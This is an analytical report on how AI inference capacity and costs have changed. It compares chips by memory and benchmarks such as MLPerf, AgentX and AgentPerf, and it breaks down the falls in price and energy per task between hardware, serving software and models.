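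Several layers also share one cache, which the model stores at 4-bit precision. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter as much as in V4-Flash. At 142,000 tokens, it takes 126 megabytes, compared with 5 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. Increasing the context from 4,000 to 1 million tokens raises the arithmetic for each output token by only a quarter.

DeepSeek keeps these caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so the server doesn't have to repeat the whole prefill when a user returns to a session days later. It saves space by keeping the window of recent tokens for only a few minutes. If the window is missing, the server rebuilds an approximate version from the last 128 tokens, since an exact one would need thousands. The approximation can change the model's outputs slightly, though DeepSeek found almost no loss of quality. Unlike batching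 or paged memory, most of these savings require a newly trained model, so an operator can't add them to Kimi K2.6 with a software update.

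## Has usable inference capacity grown faster than FLOP/s?

DeepSeek's small caches, more memory and faster links between chips all let a chip serve more users without changing its rated FLOP/s. Growth in FLOP/s can therefore understate growth in the number of users the world's chips can serve. Li estimates that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×, so capacity per unit of compute grew about 1.8×. Most of that gain probably reflects the growing share of newer chips, since an estimate based on chip sales would miss most improvements in serving software.

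### Why a FLOP is not a consistent unit

FLOP/s is an inconsistent unit for inference. Chips with equal ratings can serve different numbers of users, because a chip also has to hold the model, read it from memory and exchange results with other chips. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) models these limits in a way that applies to any hardware, focusing on memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the time chips spend synchronising with one another.

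Two chips with the same FLOP/s rating can serve very different numbers of agents because of memory capacity alone. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent but has 76% more memory. Suppose a server runs Kimi K2.6, whose weights take up 500 gigabytes, for coding agents whose caches take up 5 gigabytes each. Eight H100s have 140 gigabytes left for caches, enough for 28 agents. Eight H200s have 628 gigabytes left, enough for 125. The weights take up the same space in both servers, so 76% more memory makes room for 4.5 times as many agents.

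| System | Memory per chip | Left for caches, per chip | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 80 GB | 17.5 GB | 3.5 |
| Eight H200s | 141 GB | 78.5 GB | 16 |
| Eight B300s | 288 GB | 225.5 GB | 45 |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 288 GB | 281 GB | 56 |

The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's rated 8-bit speed, but 16 times as many agents fit on each chip. The GB300 rack also fits more agents per chip than the B300 server, although their chips have the same amount of memory, because the rack's 72 chips share one copy of the weights.

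Limited memory bandwidth reduces these advantages if all the agents generate text at the same time. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory and a B300 takes 36, so a full B300 server produces each user's text more slowly. If the B300 has to match the H100's speed, it can serve about 26 agents per chip, which is 7 times as many as the H100 instead of 13 times.

Actual gains can also be larger than any of the hardware ratios. According to vLLM (2026), Vera Rubin racks delivered 7.8 times as much throughput per chip as GB200 racks on AgentX at the same speed per user. Rubin has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, 1.7 times the link bandwidth and 3.5 times the dense 4-bit FLOP/s. The vLLM team gives the FLOP/s ratio as 5×, but this appears to compare a sparse rating with a dense one. As with Nvidia's 30× result, the GB200 racks may have been close to their speed limit and able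 to serve few users.

Chips also differ in how much of their rated speed software can reach. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report in *AWS Challenger* that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens in some tests. They attribute Trainium3's result partly to Amazon's low costs and partly to the chip's design. Amazon designed it from the start to work on blocks of numbers, while Nvidia added matrix units to a graphics processor and then more hardware to keep those units supplied with data.

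A chip's inference output depends on how fast each user's text has to arrive, so even a complete list of its specifications doesn't give a single figure for capacity. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency together. Erdil's model searches through batch sizes and ways of splitting a language model across chips to find the fastest generation at each cost per token. This gives a curve of speed against cost for each chip. Two chips' curves can cross, in which case the better chip depends on the speed the operator needs.

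### What the main benchmarks measure

Benchmarks measure parts of this curve on real systems. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf Inference and the newer MLPerf Endpoints. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which includes AgentX, and Artificial Analysis runs AgentPerf.

| Benchmark | Workload | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | Set tasks on set models | Throughput, with or without latency limits |
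| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 | Coding and business workflows | Throughput and speed at each number of requests |
| AgentX | Recorded Claude Code sessions | Throughput per chip, dollar or megawatt at each speed |
| AgentPerf | Coding sessions of up to 200 turns | Agents served per megawatt at a set speed |

In MLPerf Inference's offline mode, all requests are available at the start, so only total throughput matters. In server mode, requests arrive over time and the system has to meet latency limits. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* that version 6.1, released in September, added tests of agents and of systems that look up documents before answering.

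A cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips had the highest throughput on DeepSeek R1 in both modes, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 systems had only 288 chips, so AMD's cluster could have won even if each of its chips was only 57% as fast as Nvidia's. A Vera Rubin system with 72 chips was 95% faster than GB300. vLLM reports an advantage of up to 3.7× for Rubin over GB300 on a test with images as well as text.

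MLPerf Endpoints sends requests through an API, as customers' programs do. NVIDIA describes agent workloads in which the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark compares the agents' tool calls with reference values, and a separate coding test checks whether the served model can still complete whole tasks. These checks make it harder to gain speed by lowering answer quality.

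NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin delivered 5 to 10 times as much throughput per kilowatt as GB300 across Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It also reports that each user received text 3 to 5 times as fast with the same number of requests in progress. The Rubin figures are provisional until MLCommons verifies them.

SemiAnalysis launched the InferenceX benchmark, then called InferenceMAX, in October 2025. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, explain that hardware improves in yearly steps while serving software changes every day, so the benchmark has to run repeatedly to stay current. AgentX, added in August 2026, replays coding sessions after removing the prompts and code. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the replay keeps the length and timing of each request, the overlap in text between requests, and the branches where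 an agent starts subagents. Such branches appear in 44% of sessions.

SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that AgentX measures only the serving system, through latency, throughput, cache reuse and cost, and does not grade the agents' work. The settings mostly follow public recipes for open-source software, so the results are close to what an ordinary customer would get. A large AI company with its own serving software may do better.

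Results vary greatly between models. On Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that a B300 using 4-bit numbers did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100. When both ran SGLang, Nvidia's chips performed more than 20 times as well as AMD's on that model at 90 tokens a second per user. On Kimi K3, however, AMD's MI355X outperformed GB300 racks per dollar over part of the range. In that comparison, the MI355X ran AMD's own serving software and the GB300 racks ran vLLM.

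AgentPerf starts from the service that a user should receive and finds how many agents a system can support. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes three levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Level | Minimum speed for three-quarters of requests | Maximum wait for the first token in 95% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens a second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens a second | 5 seconds |
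| 3 | 180 tokens a second | 3 seconds |

The test repeatedly doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the highest number that passes. The sessions come from agents fixing problems in public code. Artificial Analysis keeps the test set private so that companies can't tune their systems to it.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that GB300 supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200. Part of the gap may reflect differences in software tuning. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system for the first results, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system itself and warns that the H200 may have more room to improve.

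AgentPerf's megawatts also differ from a data centre's because Artificial Analysis measures only the power that the GPUs and their memory draw. At Epoch AI's example site with GB200 racks, the chips received 41% of the site's power at peak, so each megawatt of grid connection would support about 41% as many agents as the benchmark reports. The ratio between two systems stays the same only if both use the same share of their power on chips.

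The word "agentic" covers quite different workloads. AgentPerf's requests have a mean of about 27,000 input tokens, while the median in AgentX's recorded sessions is 142,000. A chip with a lot of memory should therefore have a larger advantage on AgentX.

### How the operating point changes the answer

A system's operating point is the number of requests it handles at once and the resulting speed for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Vera Rubin NVL72 on MLPerf Endpoints.

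| Requests at once | Total output tokens per second | Tokens per second for each request | Wait for the first token, met by 90% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

Total output is 61 times as high with 1,536 requests, but each user's text arrives at a fifth of the speed. The higher total suits a company that processes documents overnight, while a programmer waiting for an agent benefits more from the faster response.

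NVIDIA also reports that this system, running Kimi K3 on 32 chips, produced 41,414 tokens a second with 1,024 requests and a first token within 4.7 seconds. This result seems to fit between the other two. If all three are from the same test, going from 1,024 to 1,536 requests raised output by only 18% and nearly doubled the wait for the first token.

Even the speed per user depends on how the benchmark calculates it. Dividing 41,414 tokens a second by 1,024 requests gives 40 tokens a second for each, but the benchmark's own average for that run is 50.4. For the GB300 system in the same comparison, the two figures are 46 and 56. Nvidia compared the systems at a minimum of 50 tokens a second, which both meet only by the benchmark's average.

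A similar trade-off appears in AgentX. SemiAnalysis lists three operating points for GB300 running GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model with 744 billion parameters. From the first point to the last, throughput falls from 15,727 to 3,637 tokens a second per chip, and the cost rises from $0.041 to $0.176 per million tokens. At the last point, each user receives 274 tokens a second and only about three requests are in progress, so output can't exceed about 820 tokens a second. Most of the tokens counted there must therefore be input.

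SemiAnalysis lists no H200 result at any of these three points, so GB300's improvement over H200 can't be calculated there. An advertiser can make the ratio as large as they like by choosing a comparison point close to the old system's speed limit.

Speed per user also excludes the wait before the first token, which can be long. Quilici and colleagues therefore propose dividing output tokens by the total time from request to final token. At 160 tokens a second, an answer of 444 tokens takes 2.8 seconds. With a 5-second wait before the first token, it takes 7.8 seconds, and the combined speed falls to 57 tokens a second. They consider a wait of more than 5 to 10 seconds to be at the limit of what could be called an online service.

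In serving, goodput counts only the requests that meet every latency target. If 90% of first tokens have to arrive within 5 seconds, the run with 1,024 requests meets the target, but the run with 1,536 misses it despite its higher throughput. An operator with that target has to stop adding requests before reaching maximum throughput.

The best software settings also depend on the latency target. Nexithon Technologies describes a test of TaiChi, a serving system presented in November 2026. Running prefill and decode on the same chips worked better when the first token had to arrive quickly and later tokens could be slow, while separating them worked better in the opposite case. When both targets mattered equally, TaiChi achieved up to 40% more goodput than the better of the two setups.

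### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

None of these benchmarks covers every chip in the world's supply, and their results depend on who tuned each system. To estimate the capacity of the whole supply, an analyst needs a score for each kind of chip and a way to add them up. Li introduced the Inference Performance Index for this purpose in November 2026.

The index accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, it models how many tokens each chip can produce in agentic use, with the same workload for every chip. The model distinguishes how many requests each chip serves at once, how fast it serves each request, and its total output. Total output depends on the other two, for the same reason that the Vera Rubin results do.

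Capacity here is measured in GB300-equivalents. Nexithon Technologies gives the GB300 roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, so an H100 counts as about 0.04 units. If capacity were measured by 8-bit FLOP/s, an H100 would count as 0.4 units. A million H100s would add 400,000 units to a total based on FLOP/s, but only 40,000 to one based on the index.

The rack also contributes to the gain in the index. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, though both use the same generation of silicon. The GB300's 25× gain over the H100 therefore implies a gain of about 13× for the B300 server. Rated 8-bit speed explains at most 2.5× of that, so memory, number formats and other features must account for roughly another 5×.

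Memory bandwidth can't account for the extra 5× by itself, because it rose only 2.4× from the H100 to the GB300, about as much as rated speed. Memory capacity is a better candidate. In the Kimi K2.6 example, the B300 server had room for 13 times as many agents per chip as the H100 server. The example covers one model and ignores several limits, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the example does show that a gain of this size doesn't require unusual assumptions.

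Benchmark results are also compatible with a gain of 25×. On AgentX, Quilici and colleagues measured a 12× gain per dollar for the B300 over the H100. The gain per chip was higher, because a B300 costs more than an H100. Nvidia reports up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt for the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which implies about 30× per chip, since a GB300 has twice the rated power. But the 15× figure is the largest gain at any speed, and the corresponding figure on Kimi K3 is 80× per megawatt, so a single score for a chip has to average over large differences.

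### From chip scores to world capacity

Li's growth estimate combines the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. For each date, Li multiplies the number of chips of each kind by that kind's score and adds up the results. By this method, capacity can grow faster than FLOP/s only if the mix shifts towards chips with more capacity per FLOP.

A hypothetical supply contains only H100s and GB300s, with compute measured in H100-equivalents. Each unit of GB300 compute gives 10 times as much inference capacity as a unit of H100 compute (25 ÷ 2.5 = 10).

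| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 compute | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4× |
| GB300 compute | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.3× |
| Total compute | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.6× |
| Inference capacity | 0.7 + 3 = 3.7 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 4.6× |

The GB300's share of compute rises from 30% to 62%, which is enough to reproduce both of Li's growth figures. The shares are invented, but buyers did move from Hopper to Blackwell. No chip in the example becomes faster during the year, and the software and language model stay the same.

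Nexithon Technologies credits serving software with part of the growth, along with memory and the type of workload. Software could have contributed only if Epoch AI scored the same chip higher in the second year, or if the GB300's score reflects better software than the H100's. If each chip has one score for both dates, an improvement that helps all chips equally doesn't change the measured growth. The 1.8× is then a hardware gain on a fixed workload, and any software progress is additional.

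That progress can be large. Nvidia's software raised its MLPerf Inference results by up to 1.6× between versions 6.0 and 6.1, according to HardverFokusz.hu. The AI company doubleAI used its system Maxwell to tune DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for B200 chips. The company's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times vLLM's peak throughput on AgentX, more than any comparable published GB300 result. B200s are older than GB300s and have less memory, so a chip's ranking can depend on who wrote its software.

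Cheap storage can increase usable inference capacity as much as software can. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300s for 512 simultaneous coding sessions. When the server kept caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work was reprocessing earlier text. Adding shared solid-state drives, with no change to the chips' FLOP/s or memory, raised output per GPU-hour 3.7× and increased the share of successful requests with a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%.

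If software improvements had raised output by 1.5× across all the world's chips in the same year, the number of tokens those chips could deliver would have grown 6.9× instead of 4.6×. The real figure is hard to estimate because the largest gains come from new models whose software was poor at launch, and many older chips receive little attention.

Changes in models and in how people use them could raise or lower the total. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs only a small fraction of Kimi K2.6's cache, so the same memory holds many more sessions. But the average prompt grew roughly fourfold in data NVIDIA cites from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Longer prompts use up capacity that would count as growth if the workload were fixed.

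### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

The GB300's advantage over the H100 depends on the workload. The next table keeps the invented mix of chips and changes only the GB300's capacity per FLOP.

| GB300's capacity per FLOP (H100 = 1) | Growth in inference capacity | Growth per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6× | 1.0× |
| 2 | 3.2× | 1.2× |
| 4 | 3.9× | 1.5× |
| 10 | 4.6× | 1.8× |
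| 20 | 4.9× | 1.9× |

The estimate is more robust than the 25× figure it relies on. If the GB300's true advantage per FLOP were 4× or 20× instead of 10×, capacity would still have grown between 3.9× and 4.9×. For work where the GB300 has little advantage beyond its rated speed, such as short requests to a small model, capacity would have grown only slightly faster than compute.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found no gap between growth in capacity and in compute. But it modelled only GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of supply, so it couldn't show the effect of replacing weaker chips with them.

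Bandwidth can explain only part of the new gap. Since 2022, total memory bandwidth has grown about 20% a year faster than compute. If that rate also held in Li's year, a further gain of about 1.5× per unit of compute would have to come from memory capacity, larger groups of linked chips and lower precision.

Google's and Amazon's chips add further uncertainty because their designs differ from Nvidia's and independent measurements are recent. SemiAnalysis did not have TPU results for AgentX in August 2026 but had added them by late November. If chips outside the calculation supplied a quarter of the world's compute, and their capacity per FLOP stayed at the other chips' first-year average, inference capacity per unit of compute would have grown 1.6× across the whole supply, and total inference capacity would have grown 4.1×.

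Errors in the sales data matter less if they affect all chips equally. Overestimating every chip's sales by 20% in both years would leave all the growth rates unchanged. In the two-chip example, overestimating sales of only the newer chip, the GB300, by 20% in the second year would raise estimated growth in capacity from 4.6× to 5.5× and in compute from 2.6× to 2.9×, so the gain per unit of compute would rise from 1.8× to 1.9×.

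Sales also exceed the capacity in operation. With steady growth of 4.6× a year, a one-quarter delay between sale and installation means that 32% of the inference capacity sold so far isn't running yet, compared with 21% for compute growing at 2.6×. A two-quarter delay raises these shares to 53% and 38%. Delays therefore reduce usable inference capacity more than a count of H100-equivalents would suggest. Some running chips are also used for training and research, which sales data don't capture.

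The estimate covers a single year, when many buyers were moving from Hopper to Blackwell, which can't continue indefinitely. In the two-chip example, replacing the remaining H100 compute with GB300 compute would raise capacity per unit of compute by another 1.5×. After that, capacity would grow at the same rate as FLOP/s until a chip arrived with more capacity per FLOP than the GB300.

Whether Rubin raises usable capacity faster than FLOP/s depends on the workload. Its rated 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the GB300's. In MLPerf Inference v6.1 it was only 95% faster, so if the two systems had the same number of chips, capacity per FLOP fell by more than 40%. In Nvidia's provisional test with Kimi K3, each Rubin chip produced 28 times as many tokens as a GB300, so capacity per FLOP rose eightfold. As Rubin chips reach customers, an index based on long agentic sessions with very large models would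 probably show another big jump in capacity, while one based on ordinary requests might show capacity growing more slowly than FLOP/s.

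## How much of the fall in AI prices and energy use comes from each layer?

Capacity estimates like Li's hold the language model fixed, but customers can also save money by switching to a newer model that does the same work for less. Prices reflect both kinds of saving, along with changes in sellers' profit margins. Recent studies find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by roughly 5× to 13× a year. Better chips account for at most about a fifth of that fall, measured in logarithms. Researchers attribute most of the rest to better algorithms, but their data can't separate algorithms from better serving software.

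### Price per token and price per task

These studies pick a score on a benchmark, such as 50% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. For each date, they find the cheapest model that reaches the score and record its cost. Without a fixed score, they would miss much of the improvement, because a new model often costs about as much per token as the weaker model it replaces.

Sellers charge by the token, but what matters to a customer is the cost of a finished task:

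**cost of a task = tokens used × price per token**

The two prices can move in opposite directions, because reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Since the number of tokens fell 8.6× and the cost only 3×, the price per token must have almost tripled, and an index of token prices would have shown a large increase even though the same result cost less.

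Replacing a model that answers directly with a reasoning model can raise the cost of each task even when the price per token falls. If the reasoning model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each task costs five times as much.

### The cost of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured cost per task by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages and run from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, the method gave 138 data points from 93 models.

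They fitted an equation to the data for each benchmark:

**log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time**

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It accounts for the greater difficulty of going from 90% to 95% than from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c shows how fast the cost changes at a fixed score. If c is −1.67 a year, the cost falls each year by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3.

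The main results cover only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model beat on both score and cost. Gundlach and colleagues also ran the regression on open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and serve these models, so competition should keep their prices close to what they cost to run.

| Benchmark | Models | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | All | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
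| GPQA Diamond (science) | Open-weight | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | All | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Open-weight | 4.7× | 1.9–11.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | All | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a fall of 5× to 10× a year. The software estimate is very weak because it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose.

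The cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell fastest for high scores. It fell 31× a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7× a year for the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by 3× to 18× a year. This can happen even while prices fall. If the price of a given amount of inference falls 10× but a slightly better score takes 100× as much inference, the best score costs 10× as much as before. Part of the progress on benchmarks therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models' scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to go from 50% to 79%. At a fixed cost, they rose by 0.68 logits a year, enough to go from 50% to 66%.

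### Splitting the fall into chips, competition and a remainder

To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues divide the open-weight rate by the improvement in chips. They treat the difference between the open-weight rate and the rate for other models as the effect of competition on profit margins. The table applies this method to their published rates, using the rate for all models as the total.

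| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall per year | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Chips | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remainder | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Remainder's share of the total, in logarithms | 70% | 48% |

Gundlach and colleagues slightly misread their source for chips. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but treat it as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Dividing the GPQA Diamond rate by 1.3 raises the remainder from 3.2× to 3.5×. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% a year for chips sold since 2023 would lower it to 3.1×, so the choice of chip estimate makes little difference.

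The estimate for competition is much less certain. On both benchmarks, the intervals for open-weight models and all models overlap widely, so the data are compatible with competition having no effect. The method also assumes that open and closed developers make the same technical progress. If a closed developer keeps better serving software private, its prices can fall faster for technical reasons, and the calculation would include that difference in the effect of competition.

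Competition can move prices faster than technology. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI's effective price had fallen 38% since 1 August and Anthropic's 22%. Chips improving at 1.43× a year would have cut costs by about 4% in that time. An effective price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, so competition may not explain the whole drop.

The remainder depends heavily on which models the regression includes. Across all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year. After the adjustment for chips, that becomes 0.85×, which would mean algorithms had got worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as fast responses or skills the benchmark doesn't test. The 3× therefore describes progress among the best-value models better than progress in the typical model.

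### Why estimates range from 1.7× to 900× a year

In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40× a year. Epoch AI tracked the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

The study's fastest rates also come from short periods. In May 2024, GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens and scored 53% on GPQA Diamond. By December, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model matched that score at $0.12, a roughly 60-fold fall in price in seven months. A trend fitted to the four models in this series gives a rate of roughly 900× a year, but no 900-fold fall was observed. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only about 9× a year over 19 months. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that the study is probably unusually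 vulnerable to models trained to do well on particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI's newer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), accounts for the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. It finds that costs have fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives a fall of 16× to 19× a year for mathematics and 7× to 10× for games.

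The age of a score matters even more than the subject. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. A study that tracks recently reached scores will therefore find faster falls than one that tracks older scores. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until others catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical gains.

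*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a different method and finds a much slower fall in prices. It combines benchmark scores into a single capability scale, then uses more than 20,000 posted prices to estimate how the average price per token changed at a given capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

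| Study | What it prices | Prices from | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a score | 2021–2025 | 9–900× |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 2023–2026 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark on a best-value model | 2024–2025 | 5–10× |
| Zhu | Average token at a given capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7× |

Zhu's index gives every listing similar weight, including models that few people use, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest. This explains only part of the gap, because even the lowest price among models above a fixed capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 2.3 a year in Zhu's data, depending on the threshold. Using many benchmarks may explain some of the rest, since a small model can match a large one on one test and still be weaker overall. Weighting each model by its share of tokens also increased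 the measured price fall, from about 7× a year to more than 20×, for 56 models with usage data in 2025.

Zhu's data are too limited to show how fast the cost per task has fallen. Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and the data cover 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's cost frontier. The 5–10× and 13× estimates are therefore better evidence for the cost per task, though both depend on a few benchmarks.

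### Energy per prompt

Unlike prices, energy data don't include profit margins. In August 2025, Google published figures on the energy used by text prompts in its Gemini apps. The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, divided as follows.

| Part of the system | Watt-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for traffic | 0.02 | 10% |
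| Cooling and other site overheads | 0.02 | 8% |

Each layer's share of energy use limits how much it can still save. If new accelerators used half as much energy for the same work and nothing else changed, total energy use would fall by 29%. A perfect PUE of 1.0 would save only 8%.

Google also reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33× in twelve months, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. It attributed 23× to improvements in its models and 1.4× to better use of its machines. Together these make 32×, which leaves almost nothing for new chips or more efficient data centre buildings. Google installs new TPUs every year, so the 23× may include some of the gain from chips.

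The label "model improvements" is also broad. Google's explanation of its efficiency work includes mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, but also quantisation and speculative decoding, which are serving techniques.

Google compared median prompts without controlling for answer quality. If the median prompt went to a large model in 2024 and a small one in 2025, switching models could account for much of the 23×. The median is also a poor guide to long agentic sessions, which use far more energy than a typical question. So the 33× can't be used as a general rate of progress.

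*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) separates the gains from models and chips more cleanly. It tests small language models on a range of accelerators, mostly the kind found in personal computers, and divides each model's accuracy by the power it draws. The best ratio rose 5.3× from 2023 to 2025. Newer models on the same chip accounted for 3.1×, and newer chips running the same models for 1.7×. That is about 1.8× a year from models and 1.3× from chips.

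The gain from models is much smaller than the remainder of 3.2× a year in *The Price of Progress*, probably for two reasons. The researchers measured the gain by running the old and new models themselves, so both presumably benefited from recent serving software. Their result would then leave out most of the progress in serving, which prices include. Their ratio also rises only in proportion to accuracy, so a model that answers 80% of questions correctly counts as twice as good as one that answers 40% on the same power, even if the older model would need a hundred times as much computing to reach 80%. This makes progress look slower than it does when measured at a fixed score.

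### What the remainder contains

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations needed for a task. But they calculate their remainder by dividing the fall in price by the improvement in chips, so it also includes gains that don't change the number of operations. If a provider raises its chips' utilisation from 20% to 30%, each token costs a third less but takes the same number of operations. Faster kernels and better batching have the same effect.

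On GPQA Diamond, the cost of open-weight models fell 4.6× a year, with chips accounting for 1.43×. The table shows how the split of the remaining 3.2× between serving software and models depends on what is assumed about serving. Each layer's share is in logarithms.

| Assumed gain from serving per year | Gain left for models | Chips' share | Serving's share | Models' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
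| None | 3.2× | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| 1.2× | 2.7× | 23% | 12% | 65% |
| 1.5× | 2.1× | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| 2× | 1.6× | 23% | 45% | 31% |

Nobody has measured the average gain from serving software across the market, but 1.5× a year is a moderate assumption. Nvidia's software raised some of the company's MLPerf Inference results by up to 1.6× between two successive rounds. If the average gain were 2× a year, serving software would have contributed more than models did. The gains in the table are smaller than the best results in serving tests because many of those tests start from a new model with badly tuned software.

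A provider's traffic also affects its prices. In the idealised rack running Kimi K2.6, going from 100 users to 870 raises total output sixfold. A provider that grows this much can cut its price severalfold without improving its chips, software or model, and the regression would count the saving as algorithmic.

The remainder also includes some of the progress in chips, because the 1.43× figure covers only operations per dollar and misses the gains from memory and faster links that Li's index includes. GPQA Diamond's short questions benefit less from extra memory than coding sessions do. Still, if chips had made serving 2× cheaper each year and software another 1.5×, the remainder attributed to models would be only 1.5×.

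Tracking the price of a single model holds quality constant but can miss system gains. Zhu finds that these prices fall only about 7% a year. Almost all of the decline in Zhu's index came in steps when new models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, went on sale. Old models may still have become cheaper to run, because sellers may keep an old model's list price and pass the savings on when they launch a new one. The whole price cut is then credited to the new model, including the part that came from chips and serving software.

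Distillation counts as a gain in the model, but that gain may not extend beyond benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A customer who switches to one may save less than the studies imply if some tasks fail and have to be rerun on a larger model.

Even perfect data would not give a unique split, because the layers interact, as the serving methods in the Kimi example did, and the credit each layer gets depends on the order in which an analyst adds them. A developer could at least measure the interactions by testing every combination of old and new model, chip and software at the same speed per user. That would take eight tests, and no public study has done this across the market.

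### Comparison with progress in pretraining

Estimates from pretraining exclude the effects of serving software because they measure how much less compute a new method needs to train an equally good model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several such estimates alongside the remainder from inference prices. The table shows them converted to annual factors.

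| Measure | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder in open-weight inference prices, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Pretraining compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8.0× (95%) |
| Only language-model gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09× | Not given |

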